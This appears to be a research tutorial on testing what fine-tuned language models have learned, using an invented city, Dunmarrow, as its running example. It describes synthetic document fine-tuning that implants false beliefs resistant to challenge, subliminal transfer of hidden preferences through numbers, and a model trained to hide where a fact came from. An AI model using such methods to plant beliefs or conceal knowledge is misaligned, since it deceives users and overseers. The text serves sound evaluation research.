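Arbitrary facts are a harder case, because the base model has no existing concept that supplies them. Gröger and colleagues taught models tables that paired keys with random answers. The mean of LoRA's addition alone kept 76% of the improvement after training on 100 entries, but only 14% after training on 500. Most of the larger table was evidently in the part of the addition that varied with the input.

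Vectors trained from scratch could hold about 200 entries. The models recalled 216 entries from a table of 300, but only 115 from a table of 500. Even a rank-1 LoRA held about 95% of the largest table. The test is therefore ambiguous for a small set of facts. If adding a constant vector at each layer restores twenty details about Dunmarrow, the vectors could be storing those details, as a single vector stored random words in the work of Kuratov and colleagues.

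Image models show a similar gap. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that constant vectors could reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning, but recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness when a model was instead fine-tuned to draw six fictional people. A LoRA addition of the same size recovered more.

### Traces of the training topic in unrelated text

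If fine-tuning adds a constant vector, the vector should be detectable even when the model reads text unrelated to the training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used this to work out what models had been trained on without seeing the data. They examined 33 fine-tuned versions of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, and the others had learned to give bad advice, play a word-guessing game or express a love of cats.

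1. They ran the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens, in the middle layer.
2. They translated each average difference into words. One method compares it with the output embeddings. Another inserts it into a prompt whose pattern is to repeat a word, and records which words the model then predicts.
3. They added the difference to the fine-tuned model while it answered unrelated requests. A Gemma 3 1B trained on false facts about baking, asked for a joke, produced what looked like the start of a cake recipe.
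4. They gave the words and the altered answers to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. It could also put five prompts to both models.

The agent with the differences identified the general purpose of 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could use 50 prompts but didn't have the differences. The agent with the differences also gave a detailed description, graded at least 4 out of 5, for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them. With the differences but no prompts, an agent still identified the general purpose of 82%.

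Minder and colleagues think that this constant push is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by favouring words about baking everywhere. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's running vector that lay along the average difference with the base model's value:

$$\tilde h = h_{\text{ft}} + \frac{\bar d\cdot(h_{\text{base}}-h_{\text{ft}})}{\|\bar d\|^2}\,\bar d$$

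This raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models, so the push had helped there. On ordinary text, it lowered the loss in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, as you would expect from overfitting. In Gemma 3 1B, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but replacing other directions had about the same effect.

Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 documents made a clear difference, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In Llama, the smaller addition almost eliminated the traces, but the model also adopted the false facts less fully. This reduction was much smaller in Qwen and Gemma, so most of what those two models had learned about the false facts did not depend on a strong constant direction. Broad training on conversations left little or no readable trace.

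A trace about floods and pumps in the Dunmarrow model would show that the training had a topic. It would also be a reason to suspect that the model now brings up flooding for any city. To test this, one could repeat the training with ordinary text mixed in, then ask again about the control city.

### Redirection, or working out where to push

Adding a constant vector can be called redirection for the same reason that training a single embedding can. If a model with one added vector gives different answers about Tokyo's food and Tokyo's population, the difference must come from the frozen layers, because the vector is the same for both questions. The same is true of a wrapper around an old ability.

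Gröger and colleagues found direct support for this in copies of OLMo 2 7B saved at different stages of its original training. After 9 billion tokens, LoRA could teach the model to produce at least 40 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, while constant vectors worked for only seven or eight. After 105 billion tokens, constant vectors worked for 38 to 41, so they were effective only once the original training had supplied enough of the ability.

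But the Tokyo model also learned that "City 12345" is a name for Tokyo, which redirection leaves out. The base model stored a great deal about Tokyo but could not have contained this link. The link adds only about ten bits of information, enough to pick one city out of 1,000. Once the model has it, its old knowledge supplies the population, the language and the food. By the categories used for Dunmarrow, this is a new association that behaves like an integrated concept because it connects to one, Tokyo. The risky-choice model had no comparable link to learn, since its training only had to strengthen an existing preference.

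The Tokyo model also seems to have inferred which city fits the distances, but gradient descent could have selected Tokyo without the model reasoning about it. A push towards Tokyo makes the right answer more probable in every training example. Other pushes help with some examples and harm others, so they partly cancel.

An experiment on subliminal learning shows how little reasoning this kind of selection can involve. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) told a model (Qwen2.5 7B or Gemma 3 4B) that it loved a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the model on the numbers with LoRA, and it began to prefer the same animal. Adding the average change from fine-tuning to the original model produced much of the preference, and undoing the change along that direction in the fine-tuned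 model removed more than half of the preference.

Those numbers carried slight effects of the vector that the instruction had added to the first model's activations, though nobody could infer a love of cats from them. Training on the numbers recovered a similar vector. For four of 16 animals, adding the vector to Qwen never produced the preference, and neither did fine-tuning on numbers. The effect on preferences disappeared when Blank and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

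Unlike those numbers, the distances from City 12345 contain the evidence for the conclusion, so the comparison doesn't rule out that the Tokyo model inferred it. But it does show that a correct conclusion is poor evidence of inference. A better test would vary how much evidence the training data contain. Distances to only two cities usually fit two places, and a model that had combined the clues should divide its answers between them. With a third distance, it should settle on one place.

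## Testing whether a taught fact is used like other knowledge

The model that linked "City 12345" to Tokyo could draw on everything it already knew about Tokyo. A model has no knowledge of Dunmarrow before fine-tuning, so whatever it can do with the city's elevation must come from the fine-tuning documents and from general knowledge about low-lying places. The questions below test how well it can use the elevation, in rough order of difficulty for a person.

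| Test | Question about Dunmarrow | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | What elevation would a map print beside the city's name? | The fact is tied to particular phrases |
| Reversed relation | Which harbour city lies three metres below sea level? | The model learned the fact in one direction only, which is normal |
| Two-step inference | In which country is Dunmarrow's twin city? (The documents name only Rotterdam.) | The model can't combine the new fact with an old one, at least without writing out the steps |
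| Numerical estimate | How much does the city spend on electricity each year? | The model doesn't use the fact in its reasoning, so it leaves out the pumps |
| Unrelated task | Write a program that chooses which city services to disconnect in a power shortage. | The model doesn't recall the fact unless the question points to it |
| Direct challenge | No city could stay dry that way. Are you sure? | The model was playing along, or older knowledge outweighs the new fact |

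The order of difficulty is different for language models. They often fail the reversed question, which a person would find trivial, but still give a sensible estimate.

### New wording and varied training text

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small language models from scratch on biographies of invented people. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of these people and tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography, the models could recite it but answered few of the test questions. They answered most of the questions when each person had several biographies with different wording and sentence order. Reciting a text is therefore weak evidence that a model can use the facts in it.

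Slocum and colleagues found a related effect when they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on false claims. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of prompts used to generate them. With the least variety, every document paraphrased the same description. Greater variety had little effect on answers to direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved answers to questions that depended on the claim without mentioning it. A tester who asks only direct questions would miss this improvement.

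### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model trained on "A is B" usually can't complete "B is" with A, and named this the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) defines it for any relation $R$ as handling $aRb$ well but having trouble with the inverse, $bR^{-1}a$. Models can usually reverse a statement that is in the prompt, so the difficulty is with recall from the weights.

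It follows from the way these models learn. Training raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

The sentence "Alice's husband is Bob" makes "Bob" more probable after "Alice". As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, it does not directly train the model to predict "Alice" from a context that contains "Bob". A Hebbian memory has the same limitation. If it stores a fact as $vk^\top$, looking up $k$ returns a multiple of $v$. Looking up $v$ gives

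$$vk^\top v = (k\cdot v)\,v$$

which is again a multiple of $v$ and never returns $k$.

Recent work has reduced the problem but hasn't settled what the models learn. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on facts in one direction, and it answered almost no reversed questions correctly. When they changed the mix of training data, it answered 50% of them correctly. They describe this change as a way to encourage models to learn higher-level rules.

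Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, are more sceptical about another group of remedies, which train the model to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. These remedies worked only when training explicitly made the model predict the first entity, A. Distances between the models' representations and the results of linear probes were consistent with the models storing the two directions as separate entries. Coda-Forno and colleagues call their study of the mechanism minimal, so this is a reason for caution but not yet a general finding.

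Failing the reversed question about Dunmarrow is therefore poor evidence that the model learned nothing. Passing it means little if some documents gave the elevation before the city's name, as ordinary prose often does. *RECALL* (2025) found that repeated passages in the original training text can also let a model retrieve what came earlier from what came later. A fair test needs a few facts that the documents always give in the same order.

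### Two-step inference

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models can combine two facts that they learned separately. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on facts about invented characters. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-step question is "Where was Russ's spouse born?"

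The researchers made 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, the training data also contained the two-step question and its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, the models learned only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings, and the researchers kept the two-step questions for the test.

The models recalled the individual facts perfectly and did well on the test when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In Llama and Qwen, the loss was about the same on the right answers as on randomly shuffled ones, so training had not made the right answers noticeably more probable.

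One possible cause is that the facts are stored in the wrong order. To answer immediately, the model has to look up the spouse before the birthplace, which it can't do if the first fact is stored in a later layer than the second. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, so accuracy would be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama by training the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but this did not help. Adding a training term that pushed the running vector towards the spouse's name did not help either.

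The models often succeeded when one of the facts came from their original training. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. The models also succeeded when both new facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. A two-step question about Dunmarrow should therefore combine one taught fact with one from the model's original training. Failing to combine two taught facts is normal, and the model may still have learned both well.

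Newer models have become better at combining facts from their original training. In January 2026, Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop* reported tests in which models had to answer immediately. One question asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age when he died (86, so radon). Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones correctly. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, which was better than the later Opus 4.5. These results don't show whether such models could combine two facts that fine-tuning had taught them separately.

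A model can also reach the right answer through a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because it has often seen that country mentioned near her name, or because it is a common answer. They exclude questions whose first and last items might have occurred together in training. Such overlap is hard to check for in a model's original training data but easy to check for in fine-tuning documents, which the tester can search. For the twin-city question, no document that mentions Dunmarrow should also mention the Netherlands.

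### How deeply a model holds a false belief

Slocum and colleagues carried out the most complete study of the harder tests. They call what they measure belief depth and divide it into three properties:

1. Generality: the model uses the claim in tasks and reasoning that are only indirectly related to it.
2. Robustness: the model keeps to the claim when it examines its own answer or when someone argues against it.
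3. Internal representation: probes classify the claim in the same way as true statements.

They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time, and compared three methods. For prompting, they had another model write 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, then used the one that worked best. For mechanistic editing, they broke each claim into single sentences and applied AlphaEdit, a later method of the same general kind as ROME. The third method was synthetic document fine-tuning, which the Dunmarrow example imitates.

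1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and likely consequences.
2. Have a language model list kinds of documents that could mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, then propose specific documents of each kind and write them. The average length is about 500 tokens.
3. Have the model criticise and revise each document. Agreement with the description and clear statements of the claim turned out to matter much more than realism.
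4. Put a short marker in front of each document, and leave the marker out of the loss. Mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts, and train on them with LoRA.

The marker and the web texts are there to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. Writing the documents for one claim cost about $80.

One of the false claims was that cakes should bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. To test generality, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. Models that had learned the false claims from documents usually applied them, and so did prompted models. Models edited with AlphaEdit did poorly on all three kinds of question.

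These scores probably overstate how well the models reasoned from the claims. The researchers left out answers that the judge found ambiguous, so a model would not lose points for hedging. The description of the imagined world also included consequences of the claim, so the documents may have already stated some of the consequences that the questions tested. To rule this out for Dunmarrow, a tester would have to check that the documents don't mention power cuts before asking about one.

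When challenged directly, the fine-tuned models mostly kept to their false claims, while the prompted ones often gave them up. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. One false claim was that Kansas voters had passed a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections. When challenged, a prompted model correctly answered that the amendment had failed, but the fine-tuned model repeated the invented result of 52% to 48%.

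This method can also detect a model that is only pretending. When Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that the claims were true, it did well on open questions but poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning.

More time to reason did not weaken the implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues gave a fine-tuned Qwen3 32B up to 1,200 tokens to think before answering, and it rarely changed its position while reasoning. They suggest that current training may not teach models to question what they believe, which would explain part of what looks like deep belief.

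### Claims that contradict basic knowledge

The method worked much less well for claims such as the inverse cube law of gravity. Models often rejected these claims when challenged, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge. The probability the base model gave to the false answer predicted how well the claim would take hold, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most tests. A likely reason is that a claim about gravity conflicts with far more of what the model has learned than a claim about a recent sports contract does.

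Dunmarrow is one of the easier cases, because the model has no older facts about the city. Claims about it could still be harder to implant if they were physically impossible. Plausible claims have a different problem, because a model may already give them as answers before fine-tuning. Even the unmodified Llama often gave the "implanted" version of events that happened after its training data ended. Every test therefore has to be run on the base model too.

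Slocum and colleagues put a notice on every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, but this weakened the model's belief in only the most blatantly false claims. When they asked the model about such a document, it easily recognised that the contents were false. It had evidently learned the claim without connecting it to the warning, which is a reason to doubt that fine-tuning is anything like a reader weighing evidence.

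### Knowing a fact but not using it

Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, report less success on practical tasks. They used this method at Apollo Research, mainly on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open models with 20 and 120 billion parameters. The models could often state an implanted fact when asked but then ignored it in tasks where it mattered.

They got better results by leaving out the marker and the web texts and writing documents closer to the task. If the model has to reorganise a TypeScript program, a document stating that European regulators prefer defensive programming may have no effect, while one explaining which error handling those regulators require in TypeScript services is more likely to work.

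These changes make the model more useful for their experiments but also make the test easier to pass. If the documents describe the same task as the test, passing shows little more than recall. Leaving out ordinary text also strengthens the constant push towards the training topic that Minder and colleagues measured, so the model may bring up the fact where it doesn't belong.

When the Dunmarrow model fails to protect the pumps in its program, a tester can repeat the task with a hint, such as a request to consider the city's geography. If the model then succeeds, it had stored the fact and could use it but had not retrieved it. If the hint makes no difference, the model may be unable to apply the fact, or fine-tuning may have damaged its ability to program. Højmark and Scheurer saw lower scores on general tests after this kind of training, and the larger gpt-oss model ended its answers in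 gibberish at rates between 2% and 10%. Repeating the task for a real city would show whether damage is the cause.

### Passing the tests without storing the fact

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) got a model to pass some of these tests with a fact that was never in the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact in a tagged section of the prompt. Then they put a new false fact in the tag and asked the model questions about it. An answer counted only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning.

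On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. On questions about consequences and on numerical estimates, the trained model did nearly as well as models fine-tuned on documents about a single fact, except when the fact was about an event after its original training data ended. It did worse when the questions assumed the opposite of the false fact.

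This model's weights contained a general habit of treating tagged text as its own knowledge, but the fact itself was only in the prompt. Tests of how a model uses a fact therefore can't show by themselves that the fact is in the weights. A tester should also check that nothing in the prompt supplies the fact, including hidden instructions and any documents a search tool has added.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. After two rebuttals, it still asserted the false fact in 55% of conversations, compared with 47% before this extra training and 0.6% for the original model. They warn that the reward closely resembled their measure of belief, which makes the measure harder to trust. The model may have learned to hide where the fact came from without believing it more firmly.

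They also measured a side effect of fine-tuning on documents about a single false fact. They asked the models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as the "Ondari River". The original Qwen3 8B gave the invented things an average probability of 0.8% of being real. After ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning, this rose to 34%, although the models were still just as sure about real things. A model trained on the Dunmarrow documents might likewise accept any invented city and fill in the details, which is another reason to ask about a city the documents don't mention.

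### How probes for truth can mislead

A linear probe for truth computes a score from an activation $h$,

$$\sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

and training sets $w$ and $b$ so that the score is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. Slocum and colleagues trained such a probe on general-knowledge questions and then applied it to the implanted claims. They counted a claim as implanted only if the probe classified it as true and the fact it replaced as false.

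Most claims passed the probe's test, even when they appeared only in the model's prompt. However, prompted models often dropped them when challenged. The probe apparently detected what the model was treating as true in the current text, which can differ from what it will continue to assert.

A probe can also respond to style. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for truth and the second for whether the statement came from synthetic documents. A genuine fact has the activation $(1, 0)$ and an implanted false claim has $(1, 1)$, so the model represents both as true. A probe with $w = (0, -1)$ and $b = 0.5$ still separates them, using only the second number. If we also implant true facts through synthetic documents, they have the activation $(1, 1)$, so no probe can label them true and the false claims false.

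Slocum and colleagues used this control in their strictest test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The probe detected most of the false claims, but it missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

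When the researchers removed the implanted true facts from the probe's training data, the probe detected more of the claims about earlier events, probably because it could now use traces of the synthetic documents. Besides ordinary signs of falsehood, one such probe used features for hypothetical scenarios and for things being normal or typical. It may have used the features for normality because the synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text does. A probe's ability to separate implanted claims from genuine knowledge therefore doesn't prove that the model disbelieves those claims.

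| Possible problem | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe reads information that the model does not use | Shift the activations along $w$, and along a random direction by the same distance, and compare how much the answers change |
| The probe responds to the style of the training documents | Implant true facts with the same kind of documents |
| The probe has learned the subjects of its training examples | Test it on subjects that it has not seen |
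| The probe can fit almost anything | Train it again with shuffled labels |
| The base model already represented the claim as true | Apply the same procedure to the base model |

The first control matters most for a claim about use, because a model could encode Dunmarrow's elevation in a way that a probe can read but no later layer uses. The Othello-GPT experiments included an intervention of this kind.

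To avoid training a probe on true and false examples, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation in a middle layer would affect the final running vector and then compares the result with the output embeddings. They counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false" or "mistaken". In the original Qwen3 8B, the count averaged 0.53 just after a false fact in the tag and 0.007 just after a true one. In the model trained to accept tagged facts, it averaged 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones.

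Further checks weaken the conclusion that a low count shows acceptance. The count also fell for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones, so a low count may reflect a general change rather than a judgement about one fact. Before reinforcement learning, the count did not help predict which false facts the model would keep under pressure. Afterwards, the model was somewhat less likely to keep facts with higher counts.

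### A concept or a large set of associations

A model that passes every test about Dunmarrow could have one representation of the city that supports all its answers, or a separate learned association for each kind of question. Researchers disagree about whether this difference matters.

Slocum and colleagues draw on philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, for whom a system has a belief if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a believer. On that view, a model that uses the elevation correctly everywhere believes it, however the weights store it. Sutradhar and Roger are more cautious and use "believes" to mean only that a model behaves as if a fact were true. Slocum and colleagues also examine the model's internals in their third measure, so they don't rely on behaviour alone.

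Coda-Forno and colleagues argue that passing a test doesn't show that a model has a unified concept. A model that stores the two directions of a fact separately could answer questions in both directions without drawing on a common source. Niu and colleagues make a similar objection to model editing, citing an edit that changed the answer about a toothache but not the answer about tooth pain.

The number of possible questions gives some reason to think the model uses a shared representation of each fact. If it knows 20 facts about the city and can use each in 50 ways, storing every answer separately takes 1,000 associations. Storing each fact once, along with 50 general methods for using them, takes about 70 pieces, and the base model probably had most of the methods already. Success on many randomly chosen combinations of fact and use is hard to explain by separate storage unless the training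 documents contained those combinations. However, the 40,000 documents may well have contained a large share of them.

A better experiment is to change one fact and check which other answers change. After the model has passed the tests, it is trained briefly on short texts that change Dunmarrow's elevation to ten metres above sea level and mention nothing else. If its answers draw on a shared representation, the model should no longer predict that a power cut would flood the streets, and its estimate of the electricity bill should fall. If it gives the new elevation but still predicts a flood, it probably stored the flood separately. A mixed result is quite possible, because a model can have a shared representation for some uses and separate associations for others.

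The model's knowledge of Dunmarrow should be judged against its knowledge of real places, because models also fail reversed questions about facts from their original training and combine those facts only some of the time. Running the same tests on a real low-lying town that the model has read about roughly as often would show whether its knowledge of Dunmarrow is unusually shallow or has the same limits as its other knowledge.

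## A worked assessment of one fine-tuned model

Suppose a team fine-tunes an open model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 documents about Dunmarrow and wants to know what the model has learned. The documents contain 40 facts about the city, such as its elevation, its twin city and the year each pumping station opened. All figures for Dunmarrow and its models are invented, but figures credited to a named study are real. The team starts with the steps that take the least effort, because a bad result there can make the more demanding ones pointless.

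### The claim and the base model

The team claims that the model has integrated the 40 facts. Before training anything, they write down two results that would refute this. The first is that the model leads the comparison models by less than 30 points on questions about the facts' consequences, such as what a long power cut would do. The second is that the model gives the same answers about a city it has never read about.

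Setting the threshold in advance stops the team from lowering it afterwards. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) had taught a model to reason in Greek and wanted it to obey requests to think in English. They set their target before using reinforcement learning, so they had to report that the gain of 9.1 points was real but fell short of it.

The team then puts every test question to the base model twice, once without the facts and once with all 40 in the prompt. The score without the facts shows how much the model can guess, and the score with them shows whether it can do the task at all. If it can't predict a flood even when the prompt says that electric pumps keep the city dry, its failure to predict one after fine-tuning is no evidence about what it stored.

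### The comparison runs

| Run | Training | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Main | All weights, on the Dunmarrow documents | What the model has learned |
| Format | All weights, on the same kinds of document about Ostrell, an invented hill town | How much comes from the style of the documents |
| Shuffled | All weights, on the Dunmarrow documents with the answers swapped between similar facts | How much comes from the topic and the names |
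| Attention only | Dunmarrow documents, everything except attention frozen | Whether the model can write about the city this way while learning few of the facts |
| Feed-forward only | Dunmarrow documents, everything except the feed-forward layers frozen | Whether these layers can learn the facts by themselves |
| Embeddings frozen | Dunmarrow documents, input and output embeddings frozen | Whether learning the facts requires new embeddings |

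Training each of these with three random seeds takes 18 runs. The team can start with the main, format and shuffled runs, and train the other three kinds only if the main model has learned something that the format and shuffled models have not.

The base model alone is a poor reference because it has had no training on documents of this kind. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) compares models trained to forget facts with a model retrained from the same base without those facts. It also compares retrained models that differ only in their seed, to measure how much difference the seed alone makes. The team can do the same with its three format models.

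### Questions about the city

The team writes five questions per fact for each of three tests, or 200 questions per test: new wording, two-step inference and consequences. They add one reversed question per fact, and search the documents to make sure none contains the answer to a two-step or consequence question. They also ask the main model about the consequences of a power cut in Ostrell, which it has never read about, and have a second model argue against its correct answers.

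The questions should vary in form as well as in vocabulary. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained the 410-million-parameter Pythia on invented capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". The model completed 99.5% of these statements correctly, but none of the prompts written as list entries, "- Capital of X:". When they first trained it on other capitals in five different forms, it answered 97.7% of the list prompts about the new capitals correctly, although neither stage of training had used the list form. Even when the first stage gave every country the wrong capital, the score rose to 63.9%. A model that has stored a fact can therefore fail a question about it because it has not learned to respond to that form of question.

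### Tests that need the weights

To test for a constant direction, the team takes the average change in the running vector on unrelated texts and adds it to the base model. Adding a vector to the fine-tuned model would answer a different question. Jang and colleagues did that with a vector built from phrases like "The value of X is", which contain nothing about capitals. The vector raised the score on list prompts from 0% to 92.1% by giving the model access to facts already in its weights.

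If the vector does restore the answers in the base model, redirection is likely but not certain. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that steering vectors often performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning on maths problems, and interprets the vectors as amplifying features the model already had. That interpretation relies on the working assumption that a vector can't create new features, but Kuratov and colleagues showed that a vector can itself store text.

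Next, the team grafts weights from the main model into the format model, at the subject's name and at the last token. The main experiments in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* put the fine-tuned weights into the base model, but the format model is more useful here because it already writes in the documents' style and has read nothing about Dunmarrow. So if the graft restores an answer, a change of style is unlikely to be the cause.

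The last test is whether the main model only needs practice. The team briefly trains the main and format models on two-step questions about half of the facts, tests them on the other half, and then swaps the halves. Kaleem ran a similar test on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Qwen3 (0.6 billion). Some of these models had learned to withhold facts while their lower layers stayed frozen, so those layers still encoded the facts. These models answered questions as badly as models that were never taught the facts, but after retraining on half of the facts, they improved more than the never-taught models on the other half.

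Kaleem's results are also a reason not to rely on one internal test. After standard unlearning methods, probes often detected no more trace of the facts than in a model that had never been taught them, yet the same models relearned the facts faster than the never-taught model learned them.

### The results

The scores are averages over three seeds, and all of them are invented.

| Measurement | Result | For comparison |
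|---|---|---|
| New wording | 95% | Base 2%, format 3%, shuffled 6% |
| Reversed | 8% | Base with the facts in the prompt 95% |
| Two-step, with the steps written out | 12% | Base with the facts in the prompt 83% |
| Consequences | 14% | Shuffled 12%, base with the facts in the prompt 79% |
| Dunmarrow's consequences wrongly predicted for Ostrell | 11% | Base 10% |
| Correct answers kept under challenge | 61% | Base with the facts in the prompt 35% |
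| New wording, attention-only run | 4% | Main 95% |
| New wording, feed-forward-only run | 93% | Main 95% |
| New wording, embeddings frozen | 94% | Main 95% |
| New wording, base model plus the constant vector | 2% | Base 2% |
| New wording, format model with main weights at the name and last token | 88% | Main weights at every other position 5% |
| Two-step after practice on other facts | 15% | Format model 3% before practice, 7% after |

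Format learning can't explain the main model's 95% on new wording, because the format model writes in the same style and scores 3%. The shuffled model was trained on just as much text about Dunmarrow and learned the same names, but it scores only 6%. The main model must have learned which answer belongs to which fact.

The reversed score is normal for facts that the documents always state in one direction, so it counts neither for nor against the claim.

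The conclusion depends on the two-step and consequence scores. The base model does well on both tests when it is given the facts. The main model can state the facts but rarely uses them, and it scores only two points higher than the shuffled model, far below the 30 points the team required. It also doesn't predict floods in Ostrell, so there is no sign of redirection.

When challenged, the main model abandons fewer answers than the base model does with the facts in its prompt. This result is more favourable, but a model can keep an answer without connecting it to anything else.

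The three restricted runs provide little evidence for or against the verdict. They show that this model could learn the facts in its feed-forward layers and without new embeddings. The attention-only result matches what Kaplan and colleagues found in Qwen2.5, and the same caution about learning rates applies.

The constant vector restores none of the answers, while the graft restores most of them, so the new facts are in weight changes that a general push towards floods and pumps can't replace. Practice on two-step questions helps the main model no more than it helps the format model, which suggests that the main model doesn't fail these questions merely because they are unfamiliar. We conclude that the model has stored the 40 facts as isolated associations.

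### Changing two results

If the two-step score were 66% instead of 12%, and the consequence score 70% instead of 14%, with everything else unchanged, the main model would score 58 points higher than the shuffled one on consequences and still would not predict floods in Ostrell. The verdict would then be that the main model had learned an integrated concept, despite its 8% score on reversed questions.

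If the Ostrell score had also risen, to 68%, the answers about consequences could have come from a general tendency to predict floods. The two-step answers would still show that the model uses individual facts about Dunmarrow, so the result would be a mixed case, with some integration and some redirection.

### How precise a score of 70% is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample of all the questions that someone could have asked. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error is

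$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 70% on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.2 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, on each side, from 64% to 76%.

However, the 200 questions cover only 40 facts. If the model can't reason from the city's elevation, it will probably fail all five questions about it, so the fifth adds little information. With $m$ questions per fact and a correlation of $\rho$ between the results for the same fact, Miller's correction for related questions becomes

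$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]}$$

With $m = 5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the standard error rises to 5.6 points and the interval widens to 11 points either way. The 200 questions then give the same precision as about 67 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

To compare two models, the team can average the five results for each fact and subtract one model's average from the other's. The resulting 40 differences, one per fact, account for the questions about each fact being related and for some facts being harder for both models. The main model's two-point lead over the shuffled model is the average of these differences. If their standard deviation is 20 points, the standard error is $20/\sqrt{40}$, or 3.2 points, so the interval runs from −4 to +8 and includes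 zero. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a mixed-effects model that extends such comparisons to more than two models.

The usual formula also works badly for small tests. The main model got 3 of the 40 reversed questions right, and the formula gives an interval from −0.7% to 15.7%, although a score can't be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

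$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$. For 3 out of 40, it runs from 2.6% to 19.9%.

In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Correcting for related questions did not fix this on small tests, so intervals based on 40 facts are probably still a little too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

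### Why one run is not enough

These intervals describe one finished model. Another run on the same documents can give a different model, because the seed changes the order of the data and, with LoRA, the starting values of the added matrices. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The interval for their 1,000 questions, about 3.4 points either way, does not cover this variation. They had spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes that were smaller than the spread between seeds.

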